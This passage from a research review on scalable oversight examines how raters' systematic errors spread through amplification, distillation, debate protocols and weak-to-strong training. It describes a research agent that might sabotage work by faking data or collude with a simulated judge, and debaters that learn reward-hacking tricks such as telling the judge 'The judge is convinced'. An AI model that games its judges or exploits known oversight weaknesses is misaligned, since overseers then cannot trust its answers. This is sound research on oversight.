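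However, a tree only has to be more accurate than answering the whole question at once. Shin and colleagues show that a tree meets this condition whenever the chance of an error in any part, plus the chance that correct parts combine wrongly, is below the error rate of the direct answer. If one wrong leaf makes the whole answer wrong, someone who reads the entire lease and errs 30% of the time is more reliable than the tree with one rater per clause, but the tree with three independent raters per clause is ten times more reliable than that person.

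### How distillation passes the errors on

After each round, a new model learns to give the tree's answers directly. This distillation acts like a vote with a very large number of voters, so it removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a long clause forbids subletting, and raters are asked whether subletting is forbidden. Those who read the clause answer correctly, but 60% don't read it and answer "no". With three raters, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. A model trained on many such answers learns that "no" is more likely for long clauses of this kind, and if it always gives its most likely answer, it says "no" every time. On a short clause where 1% of raters slip at random, the same model learns to be right every time.

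In the next round, a person asks whether the tenant may let the flat to students over the summer. The model's answer is that no clause forbids it. The person combines this with the other subanswers and concludes "yes", and the next model learns to give that answer to the whole question. A round later, somebody planning housing for 50 interns asks which of several flats are available, and the answer includes this one. The long clause no longer appears in the exchange. Christiano and colleagues note that training discards the decomposition and that the final model may reach its answers in a quite different way, so there may be no faulty step left to inspect.

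Errors spread further with each round. If the distilled model always gets the same 2% of small questions wrong, and these are scattered at random, then 18% of questions built from ten small ones include an error. For questions built from ten of these larger questions, the share is 87%. Additional copies of the model give the same wrong answers.

In the 2018 design, H's habits can also spread through H′, which learns from thousands of H's decisions and then makes the same kinds of decision on far more questions. If H tends to skip long clauses, H′ can learn to skip clauses based on their length, just as a reward model can learn to favour long answers on contract questions.

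Shin and colleagues measured how errors build up over repeated rounds. Small models learned to find a route through one room, then trained for twelve rounds on composed routes through up to 13 rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of two to 13 rooms, and one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%. Both averages are lower than the 96% and 25%, approximately, that would result if rooms failed independently at the starting rates.

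Rules for combining answers can also introduce errors. In an addition task, the models split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks and joined the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks correctly add up to 33 and 105, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405. Accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell, until the researchers filtered out sums with a carry between blocks. The filtered models still learned to solve such sums, probably because they had learned to carry within a block and applied the same skill between blocks. Distillation can evidently correct some gaps in its training data, just as a student can correct a teacher's mistakes by treating similar cases alike.

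On more realistic tasks, language models of three sizes answered questions that take two to four steps, such as when the person who issued a certain proclamation died. Training on composed answers improved all three, while training on the models' direct answers did little. But only 45% of the smallest model's composed answers were correct in the first round, against 65% for the largest, and the smallest model improved least. The researchers prove that a new model's error rate is at most twice that of the answers it was trained on, given enough data, successful training and a model able to represent the right answers. That limit exceeds 100% when more than half the answers are wrong, so it guaranteed nothing for the smallest model in the first round.

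Imperfect labels were more useful when later training corrected the errors they introduced. On a task that applied five operations to a string, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. After brief training on composed labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning used a program that checked answers and rewarded only correct ones, which developers don't have for questions that no person can check.

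A developer who finds a bad leaf can correct it, and in the 2018 design the correction could spread up through the levels because X keeps training on fresh answers. Finding the leaf is harder, because the answers at each level agree with those below, and the copies of the model agree with one another because they all learned the same mistake.

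## The view that oversight can tolerate a limited share of unknown errors

If nobody can tell which answers in a tree are wrong, a developer could look for a procedure whose result stays the same even when some answers are wrong. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed one in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal treats errors the same whether a rater has never heard of Harrisburg or ignored the instructions, provided that raters get a small enough share of all questions wrong.

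### The human as an oracle

Theoretical work on debate borrows a model from computer science. A procedure, M, works through a hard question in many steps and consults an oracle, H, whenever it needs a human judgement. The oracle is a black box that answers M's questions without showing how it reached the answers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), M corresponds to a plan in ordinary language, and each query to the oracle corresponds to asking a human to judge one question. To review a lease, for example, the plan might be to ask a person about each clause and combine the answers.

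Running M in full would require too many human judgments. If every argument has ten possible replies and the replies go six levels deep, people would have to judge a million branches. A debate follows only one branch. The debaters choose it, so if both play well, the result is evidence of who would have won if people had judged the whole tree. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which player is better, although they try only a few of the possible moves.

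At best, debate reproduces M(H), the answer M would give if it consulted H throughout. The theory also needs M(H) to be safe, and Irving points out that this already assumes M repeats questions often enough to deal with random errors and finds other questions wherever people are reliably wrong. A developer is more likely to have a procedure that would be safe with correct answers, or perhaps with random errors, but is unsafe with real people.

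### What a safety case needs from its judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on this claim in a more practical argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data. The company trains the agent through debate, continues training it during use and keeps it in an offline datacentre, where a few bad actions should do little harm.

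Buhl and colleagues argue in their sketch that debate training makes the agent's answers match those of M, apart from small disturbances, and that M's answers are mostly true. The second claim depends on the judge, a model that simulates human judgement. They therefore need limits on how far people's judgements systematically differ from the truth and how far the simulation systematically differs from people's judgements. They expect random errors to cancel out during training.

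To measure people's errors, they suggest trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They acknowledge that people may do worse in other subjects, that tests for familiar biases would miss unfamiliar ones, and that it is unclear what error rate would be low enough. Their main worry about the simulation is that the simulating model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Although they exclude questions involving value judgements, they still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also propose letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Irving, who worked on the sketch, published a version of this idea shortly afterwards.

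### Letting the attacker overwrite answers

Irving assumes that the human, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how likely each question is to come up. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong. Reliability amplification requires failure to be unlikely on every question, but Irving's assumption allows people to be reliably wrong about some. Irving hopes other methods can deal with errors in known places. One candidate is a forum proposal, *Can we trust the judge?*, in which a third model flags subclaims that seem likely to exploit human biases.

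In Irving's debate, a defender argues that a statement is true and an attacker tries to refute it. The attacker also chooses a set of questions, R, that makes up at most ε of μ. Whenever a person answers a question from R, the attacker may replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win if and only if it has an argument that survives errors on an ε share of questions, wherever those errors fall.

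Suppose the defender of a false statement relies on people's mistakes. These make up at most ε of μ, so the attacker can include all of them in R and substitute the correct answers. The debate then uses correct answers, and the defender loses. This requires the attacker, but not the developer, to know which answers are wrong.

The drawback is that some true statements also lose, because the attacker may replace correct answers with wrong ones. People may already have answered an ε share of questions wrongly, and the attacker can make the answers wrong on another ε share. An honest defender is therefore certain to win only if its argument would survive wrong answers on a 2ε share of μ.

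For a small example, let ε be 1% and let μ consist of 250 equally likely questions, each with a weight of 0.4%. The attacker can then overwrite two answers. Suppose that a tenant really may sublet, and that people answer every question correctly:

| The defender's argument | Overwritten answers needed to defeat it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The landlord's letter allows it | 1 | Fails |
| None of the lease's 100 clauses forbids it | 1 | Fails |
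| The letter allows it, and so does a later email, either of which is enough | 2 | Fails |
| The letter, the email and a local law each allow it, and any one is enough | 3 | Survives |

The 100 clauses don't help, because the argument fails if any of the 100 answers is wrong. Separate supports help, but the number required depends on how many questions μ covers. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions, the attacker could overwrite 100 answers, so the defender would need 101 separate supports.

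### Which questions count

Irving considers two candidates for μ. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which consists of the questions debaters ask people once they have learned to play well. People's error rates on the two can be very different. If people are wrong on 1% of natural questions and the debaters steer half of their questions into that 1%, half of the answers will be wrong, even though people are as reliable on each question as before.

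Training rewards models for finding such questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a model as the judge, found that a model arguing without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and remarks like "The judge is convinced". An extra rebuttal brought a weakened judge close to the accuracy that the standard judge reached without it. But the weakened judge's verdicts still deteriorated during training, at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

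The attacker's power to overwrite answers solves the steering problem only if the limit on people's errors and the limit on R use the same μ. In the example, a developer has three options:

| Where the developer measures people's errors | Where the developer limits the attacker to ε | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural questions (1% wrong) | Natural questions | The attacker can correct every mistake, but an honest defender can't rely on any answer in the bad 1% |
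| Debaters' questions (50% wrong) | Debaters' questions | ε must be at least 50%, which hardly any argument survives |
| Natural questions (1% wrong) | Debaters' questions | The attacker can correct only a fiftieth of the mistakes |

The developer can learn the debaters' distribution by watching what they ask, but the natural distribution may be hard to determine. The limit on people's errors is still an assumption under either distribution.

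### Questioning a saved copy

The attacker has to commit to R, the set of answers it will reject, before the argument begins. Otherwise it could wait to see which answers the defender uses and reject exactly those. But writing out R is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so a list of just 1% of them would have 10⁷⁸ entries.

Irving avoids this problem with cross-examination, a technique from earlier debate experiments at OpenAI. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) described how people defending wrong answers to physics puzzles escaped refutation by changing what their words meant. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent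 questioned the increase, or the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the spill. No single meaning made both steps true, but the judge had too little text to notice.

Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the claim, what "the iceberg" means. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested approximations, such as having a teammate leave the room and later answer using only what was said before they left. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems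 whose solutions are far too long for a judge to read.

In Irving's protocol, a saved copy of the attacker takes the place of the list of rejected questions:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The developer saves a copy of the attacker. Anyone who wants to know whether R contains some question asks the copy whether to reject it.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that the copy doesn't reject more than ε of them.
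4. The debate proceeds, and the attacker may overwrite the answer to any question that the copy rejects.

The developer resets the copy after each use, because a copy that remembered earlier questions could reject few of them during the check and many more during the debate. The check is easy because 10,000 sampled questions are enough to distinguish a rejection rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. At 1%, the copy would reject about 100 questions, with a standard error of 10. Both debaters can also predict the copy's decisions, so the defender can try to build its argument from questions it expects the copy not to reject.

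Irving describes several limits. The copy has to work out in advance which questions to reject across a huge tree of possible arguments, which could be very hard. The developer might instead build up the set of rejected questions as the debate moves down the tree. But different branches can contain overlapping questions, so the attacker's allowance can't simply be divided between them. The result about which arguments win also assumes unlimited computing power. A realistic attacker could reject only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently, so it might be unable to cover human errors that follow no compact pattern. Irving suspects that some meaningful guarantee would remain, but he isn't confident.

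### Choosing the size of the allowance

Wei Dai, whose objections to amplification appeared earlier, replied to the post with two questions. The first was how anyone could choose ε, since experiments can't reveal people's error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and time. Comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some information about ε if the developer knows μ.

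Suppose a careful team reviews the raters' answers to 1,000 questions drawn from μ and corrects eight, which suggests an error rate of 0.8%. If the team shares the raters' mistakes on another 15 questions, the true rate is 2.3%. The review counts only the errors the team can see, so it tends to give a lower bound on the error rate, but the protocol needs an upper bound. Another commenter added that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. An ε measured on rested people who face no clever opponent may therefore be too low for a debate.

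Irving's other suggestion was for the developer to raise ε until debate stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. This gives the largest margin for error that still allows useful work, but no evidence that people's errors fit within that margin. Irving conceded that the option "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to need similar compromises for many safety settings.

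In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, so about 42% were still wrong. That is far above any workable ε, but it is a poor guide to the error rate that matters here, which is the rate on the small questions at the end of a branch. The judges ruled on whole debates about unfamiliar subjects, and about half of them began with a false general belief about those subjects. The experiment could also understate the error rate, because the debaters defended assigned statements and didn't search for claims that people would misjudge.

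When Carro and colleagues gave most members of a panel of identical models the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help. Consulting a simulated judge more often is therefore unlikely to bring its systematic errors below ε.

Dai also asked which arguments could survive the attacker at all. He offered an analogy that replaces the person with a halting oracle, a device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate concerns one particular program, and μ covers all programs equally. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of μ, so the attacker can overwrite all of them. Although the oracle never makes a mistake, the defender can win only by proving the result without its help. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply addressed only the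 choice of ε.

The objection looks serious whenever μ covers a wide range of subjects. In the subletting example, the defender needed three independent pieces of evidence when there were 250 questions and 101 when there were 10,000. With a billion questions, the defender would need more than ten million, and few true statements have that much independent evidence. A developer could restrict μ to questions about leases, so that each piece of evidence carries more weight. But then people's error rate on leases has to be below ε, and it may be higher there than average.

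Dai also asked whether the attacker chooses R after seeing the question under debate. It appears to in the saved-copy version, because the debate starts with the question and the developer saves the copy afterwards. Making the attacker choose earlier would stop it from targeting the few answers that matter, but the attacker would then need to anticipate people's mistakes on every subject that might come up.

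### Arguments that depend on a single answer

Later researchers have looked for other ways to exclude fragile arguments. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They count this fraction over the questions the procedure asks, so a developer doesn't have to choose μ. But people's error rate on those questions must stay below ε, even if the questions are unusual.

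If a procedure is robust, a checker can check a single model's work without a second debater. The model reports the answers it used, and the checker asks the oracle a random sample of the same questions. If more than 1% of the reported answers are false, 300 random checks have less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer could make a procedure more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. If those people share an error, only rephrasing could help, and only if the new wording avoids the mistake.

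*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar requirement into debate. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The attacker then either wins at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or picks one subclaim for the next round. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If the defender says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed as supporting it. That is at least a quarter of the listed papers, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the defender says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry could reverse the result, and the attacker would have to check all 50.

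They measure this sensitivity as ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For an argument that needs all 100 clauses of a lease to be harmless, ρ is 100. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. A full three-round tree with 99 subclaims at every split would have about 970,000 questions at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

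However, their protocol settles the last subclaim by comparing the defender's answer with the person's, which it assumes is correct. The limit on ρ protects against a dishonest defender, but a human mistake on the last question still decides that debate. Neither this protocol nor the one in *How to Avoid Debate* includes Irving's rule that the attacker may overwrite human answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human mistakes, but its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying it has to supply both rates, which again raises Dai's question about measuring ε.

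*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of a debate a judge needs to inspect to reach the right verdict, and concludes that oversight of complex tasks may need only minimal human judgement. Relying on fewer judgements saves labour, but it can also make oversight less tolerant of errors, because each mistake has more influence on the verdict.

### Learning from judges who make mistakes

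Irving's result describes debaters that already play as well as possible. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how debaters reach that level when they have to learn how the judge decides. After each round, the debaters see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. In one simple problem, debaters that cooperate make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge never errs, however long training lasts. If the judge errs in an average of 100 rounds, they make at least 150 mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use.

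On harder problems, the judge's errors can lead the debaters to make many more mistakes. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the debaters can keep to at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge errs in k rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. Over a long enough run, a learner that sees labels directly can bring its error rate close to the share of wrong labels, but the debaters' error rate may always stay well above the judge's.

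So even if fully trained debaters could withstand errors on 1% of questions, training with a judge who errs that often might not produce such debaters. The proofs concern problems chosen to be difficult and debaters that start with only a set of possible judges to choose between. Language models start with much more knowledge of how people judge, which could make learning easier and also make people's mistakes easier to find.

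## Is it easy for a model to learn its raters' errors?

According to the inheritance view, models easily learn raters' mistakes that follow a pattern, while the opposing view is that pretraining makes the truth even easier to learn. Researchers can test this by training a model on labels that contain known mistakes and checking whether its answers repeat them.

### A small model as the teacher

In the founding experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) trained a small language model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with correct labels and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the larger model could do the task, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about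 ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers exactly would score 0.

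On 22 language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even when the student was far larger than its teacher, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were similar in size. In predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, PGR was usually about 0.1.

That last task is the closest to real feedback training, so the low figure is a reason to doubt that models will overcome their raters' errors. But the figure doesn't measure human error, because the "correct" labels were the raters' own choices. A student model was marked wrong whenever it was right and the raters were wrong.

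Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic result. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained an 8-billion-parameter student on labels from a teacher with half a billion parameters. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for a difference.

### Signs of copying

Burns and colleagues also found that students were learning their teachers' mistakes. In the ChatGPT task, when teacher and student were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data. The student must have been learning what kinds of mistake the teacher makes, because it saw each comparison only once and so couldn't have been memorising individual labels.

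Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on this task. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by 0.15 over training to the end and by 0.10 over stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels.

High agreement between student and teacher is another sign that the student has learned the teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher gets 700 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 700. If a student agrees on 800, at least 100 of its answers must repeat the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy on all three kinds of task.

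On the questions that the teacher got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit its errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. A small model may make mistakes because it fails to detect something in the text, and a larger model that does detect it may find no pattern in those mistakes.

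Copying a mistake also doesn't erase the correct information inside the student model. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to a model's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate on the untrained student and 78% accurate after the student had trained on the teacher's faulty labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So although the student's own answers included copied mistakes, training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to extract from its internal activity, at least with a classifier fitted on correct labels.

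### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing the loss, which is the penalty that training drives down. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the teacher's label. Their confidence loss replaces that label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the teacher gives a true statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. The student's answer rounds up to 1. With the weight α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training pulls the student towards 0.825 instead of 0.3, so the student can continue to disagree with the teacher. α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learns the task from the teacher's labels.

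For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. EleutherAI found that the loss helped its 8-billion-parameter student on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

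The method strengthens the student's current answer whether or not that answer is right. It should work well when the student is right where its teacher is wrong, but it can't correct an error they share, because both parts of the target are then wrong. It also requires knowing roughly what share of answers should be "yes", since the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch fell on each side.

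A simpler idea is to train only on the labels the teacher is most confident in. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning which labels to trust, cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make training fail entirely when the new questions differ from those the teacher learned on.

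### Equally many errors of different kinds

The appendix on error structure is the most relevant to human raters. In it, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same but changed which questions were labeled wrong.

One experiment used science questions that a mid-sized model had turned into long lists of numbers. The teacher was a linear classifier that received only the first part of each list, and the student received more of it. The student could imitate the teacher perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers. It ended up only slightly more accurate than the teacher, and agreed with it far more often than the teacher was right. The researchers then randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the teacher's labels. A student trained on this set was much more accurate than the labels in it.

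They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that saw 300 numbers. The student removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own mistakes, and it finished close to that teacher's accuracy.

For the language tasks, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but put the errors in different places: on random questions, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions where a strong model was most confident of being right. PGR varied enormously between these sets. When the labels contained a small model's natural errors, the student often improved for a while and then began to copy them. It learned errors on the longest prompts, which follow a very simple rule, much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving. Raters who skip long contracts would produce errors much like those on the longest prompts,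 which suggests that a model could learn some kinds of non-compliance quickly.

The most extreme test made imitation trivial. To every question the researchers added a sentence giving the teacher's verdict and asking the student for its own. The average results were:

| How the student can find the teacher's answer | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has to predict it from the question | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
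| It can read it in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

The students in the second row had the same pretraining as those in the first, so they knew as much about the subjects. That knowledge made almost no difference once the labels were easy enough to predict. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect was close to zero. In practice, a model can't read a rater's answer in the question, so the test shows only what happens in an extreme case. We don't yet know how close human errors are to that extreme.

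### Why a small model may be too kind a stand-in

Burns and colleagues think their set-up probably makes the result look better than it would with human raters. Language models learn from human writing, so they get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, and future models will probably be very good at it. The students had no similar practice in pretraining at predicting a small model's mistakes. Larger models could therefore be worse at copying small models but better at copying people, in which case the trend with size would reverse once human raters replaced the small teacher.

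The researchers also caution that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests, along with people's correct answers, which would make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. They checked this with image models trained on pictures without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 57% of the time. Two students recovered 0.58 and 0.42 of the gap, so students can outdo a teacher without having seen human answers to the task. The researchers have no comparable reassurance about how well models imitate people.

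*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. That fits the worry that models easily learn their raters' errors, although classifying images is a fairly different task from judging arguments.

### Whether larger students always copy less

Goel and colleagues measured how much a student model's mistakes overlapped with its teacher's before training, beyond what their accuracies would produce. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained most where the overlap was smallest. The correlation was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy between teacher and student. Students still often copied the teacher's errors. Of the questions that the teacher got wrong and a student trained on correct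 labels got right, students trained on the teacher's labels got 28% wrong.

This suggests another explanation for the trend that Burns and colleagues found. Larger students may copy fewer of a small teacher's mistakes because their own mistakes are less like the teacher's, not because large models resist bad labels in general. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. A capable student may therefore be less able to correct the mistakes of a capable teacher.

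The amount of data also matters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of a smaller teacher's output. The student had a lower error than its teacher only when the data was limited. With enough data, its error rose back to the teacher's level. A teacher's word-by-word predictions contain far more information about it than a rater's choice between two answers does about the rater, so copying a person should take many more labels. But companies collect a lot of preference data, and the models that learn from it are much larger than those in most of these experiments.

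The clearest evidence against a general benefit from size comes from models with no prior knowledge to fall back on. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions, in equal numbers. He compared the probability that each model gave to the correct solution with the total for that solution and all the wrong ones the errors could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its data would put the correct share at about 50%. For models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the shares were:

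| Wrong solutions in the training data | Correct solution's share |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.3–50.7% |
| An error that depends on a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The models slightly favoured correct answers when the errors were random, but not when the errors followed one rule. No row shows a steady trend with model size. The third result is harder to interpret, because a low share could mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer rather than that they preferred the errors. In a direct comparison, the correct solution was still more likely than the particular wrong one in the data. The models did favour correct answers over one consistent rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

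In a related test, he varied the proportion of solutions that followed the false rule. At 60%, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, they preferred it in 90%. These results suggest that when most raters share an error and the model has no other information about the subject, the model favors the error at a higher rate than the share of raters who make it.

These small models learned everything from contradictory data, whereas the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiment already knew a good deal from pretraining. Together, the two experiments suggest that size protects a model from its raters' errors mainly through what the model learned in pretraining. That protection would be strong for school science, but much weaker for questions on which the pretraining text is sparse or repeats the raters' mistake.

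### Errors made by people

A few experiments have replaced the small teacher with people. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked workers to answer 1,000 instructions, with a minute or two for each, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the results. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest described woodland missing from maps, but the trained model correctly explained that a random forest is a machine-learning method. Other workers compared the people's answers with the model's and chose the model's with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time.

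So a student model can improve on people. But few of the other workers would probably have made the same mistake about random forests, so it is a poor example of a shared error. Ye and colleagues also point out that hurried people may make different errors from people who can't do the task. They tried only one size of student on the human data.

Their experiments with small models as teachers show why copied mistakes are hard to remove later. They trained students on faulty answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This brought little or no improvement when the comparisons were also unreliable. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model let the student exploit errors in the comparisons, while a strong one kept it too close to that model, which had already copied the mistakes.

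Ye and colleagues did better by correcting the training data. They split it in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the questions from the other half, whose faulty answers it hadn't seen. The same unreliable judge then chose between the old answer and the new one. They replaced up to 15% of the answers per round and trained a fresh model on the result. Replacing answers without this check made the model worse.

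*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) used a task that people do badly and whose answers are known. Annotators read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man wrote. They were right about 60% of the time. A model reached 80% when its prompt contained correctly labelled examples, but not when it contained human-labelled ones. This is weak evidence that the model copied the annotators' systematic errors. There were only 48 human-labelled examples, and their labels were barely better than chance, so random error alone could explain the result.

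Wen and colleagues also had models produce their own labels by searching for a set in which each label was predictable from the others and no two contradicted each other. These labels worked as well as correct ones on the blog task and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, truth was evidently a more natural way for a 70-billion-parameter model to sort the answers than popular belief. The method can't recover a preference that only the rater knows. It did no better than chance when the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun.

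Another pattern can stand out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, picked at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. With political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the patterns that might stand out more than the truth, but they didn't test them, and they didn't train models on a weak teacher's labels.

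Deliberately corrupting human data is a cruder test. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a small model on human preferences and used it to label data for a larger one. The method tolerated mild noise. As the experimenters poisoned more of the human data to favour harmful answers, the small model chose harmful answers more often and the larger model got worse.

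### An experiment with real raters and known answers

A decisive experiment would need real mistakes that many people share, answers known from an independent source, and student models of increasing strength. Burns and colleagues suggested a version in which eight- or nine-year-olds would label data for the strongest models available. Adults would work just as well as labelers on subjects where they have predictable misconceptions. The questions should be multiple-choice, so that researchers can tell whether a student copied the raters' wrong answer or made a different mistake. Some should concern facts discovered after the student's pretraining, so that it can't remember the answer.

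The researchers would train each student on the raters' labels, and train a copy on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They would then test both on new questions of the kind that raters get wrong. Suppose 60% of raters choose the same wrong answer to such questions, and students trained on random errors choose it 20% of the time. If students trained on the raters' labels choose it 25% of the time when small and 50% when large, stronger students inherit more of the raters' errors. If the figure falls towards 20% as students grow, the trend that Burns and colleagues found also holds when the labels come from people. Repeating the test with ten and a hundred times as many labels would show whether the result holds with more data.

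The researchers should also separately ask each student to predict what the raters would say, to see whether it avoids their mistakes only because it can't yet predict them. If a student predicts the mistakes accurately and still gives the right answers, there is much less reason to expect a more capable student to repeat them.

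## Do people judging AI answers make the same mistakes, and do models pick them up?

Voting and most methods for estimating raters' reliability help only if raters make different mistakes. The mistakes raters share matter only if they show up in the trained model. Researchers have measured both people's mistakes and the effect of those mistakes on models, but rarely in the same experiment.

### When everyone consults the same chatbot

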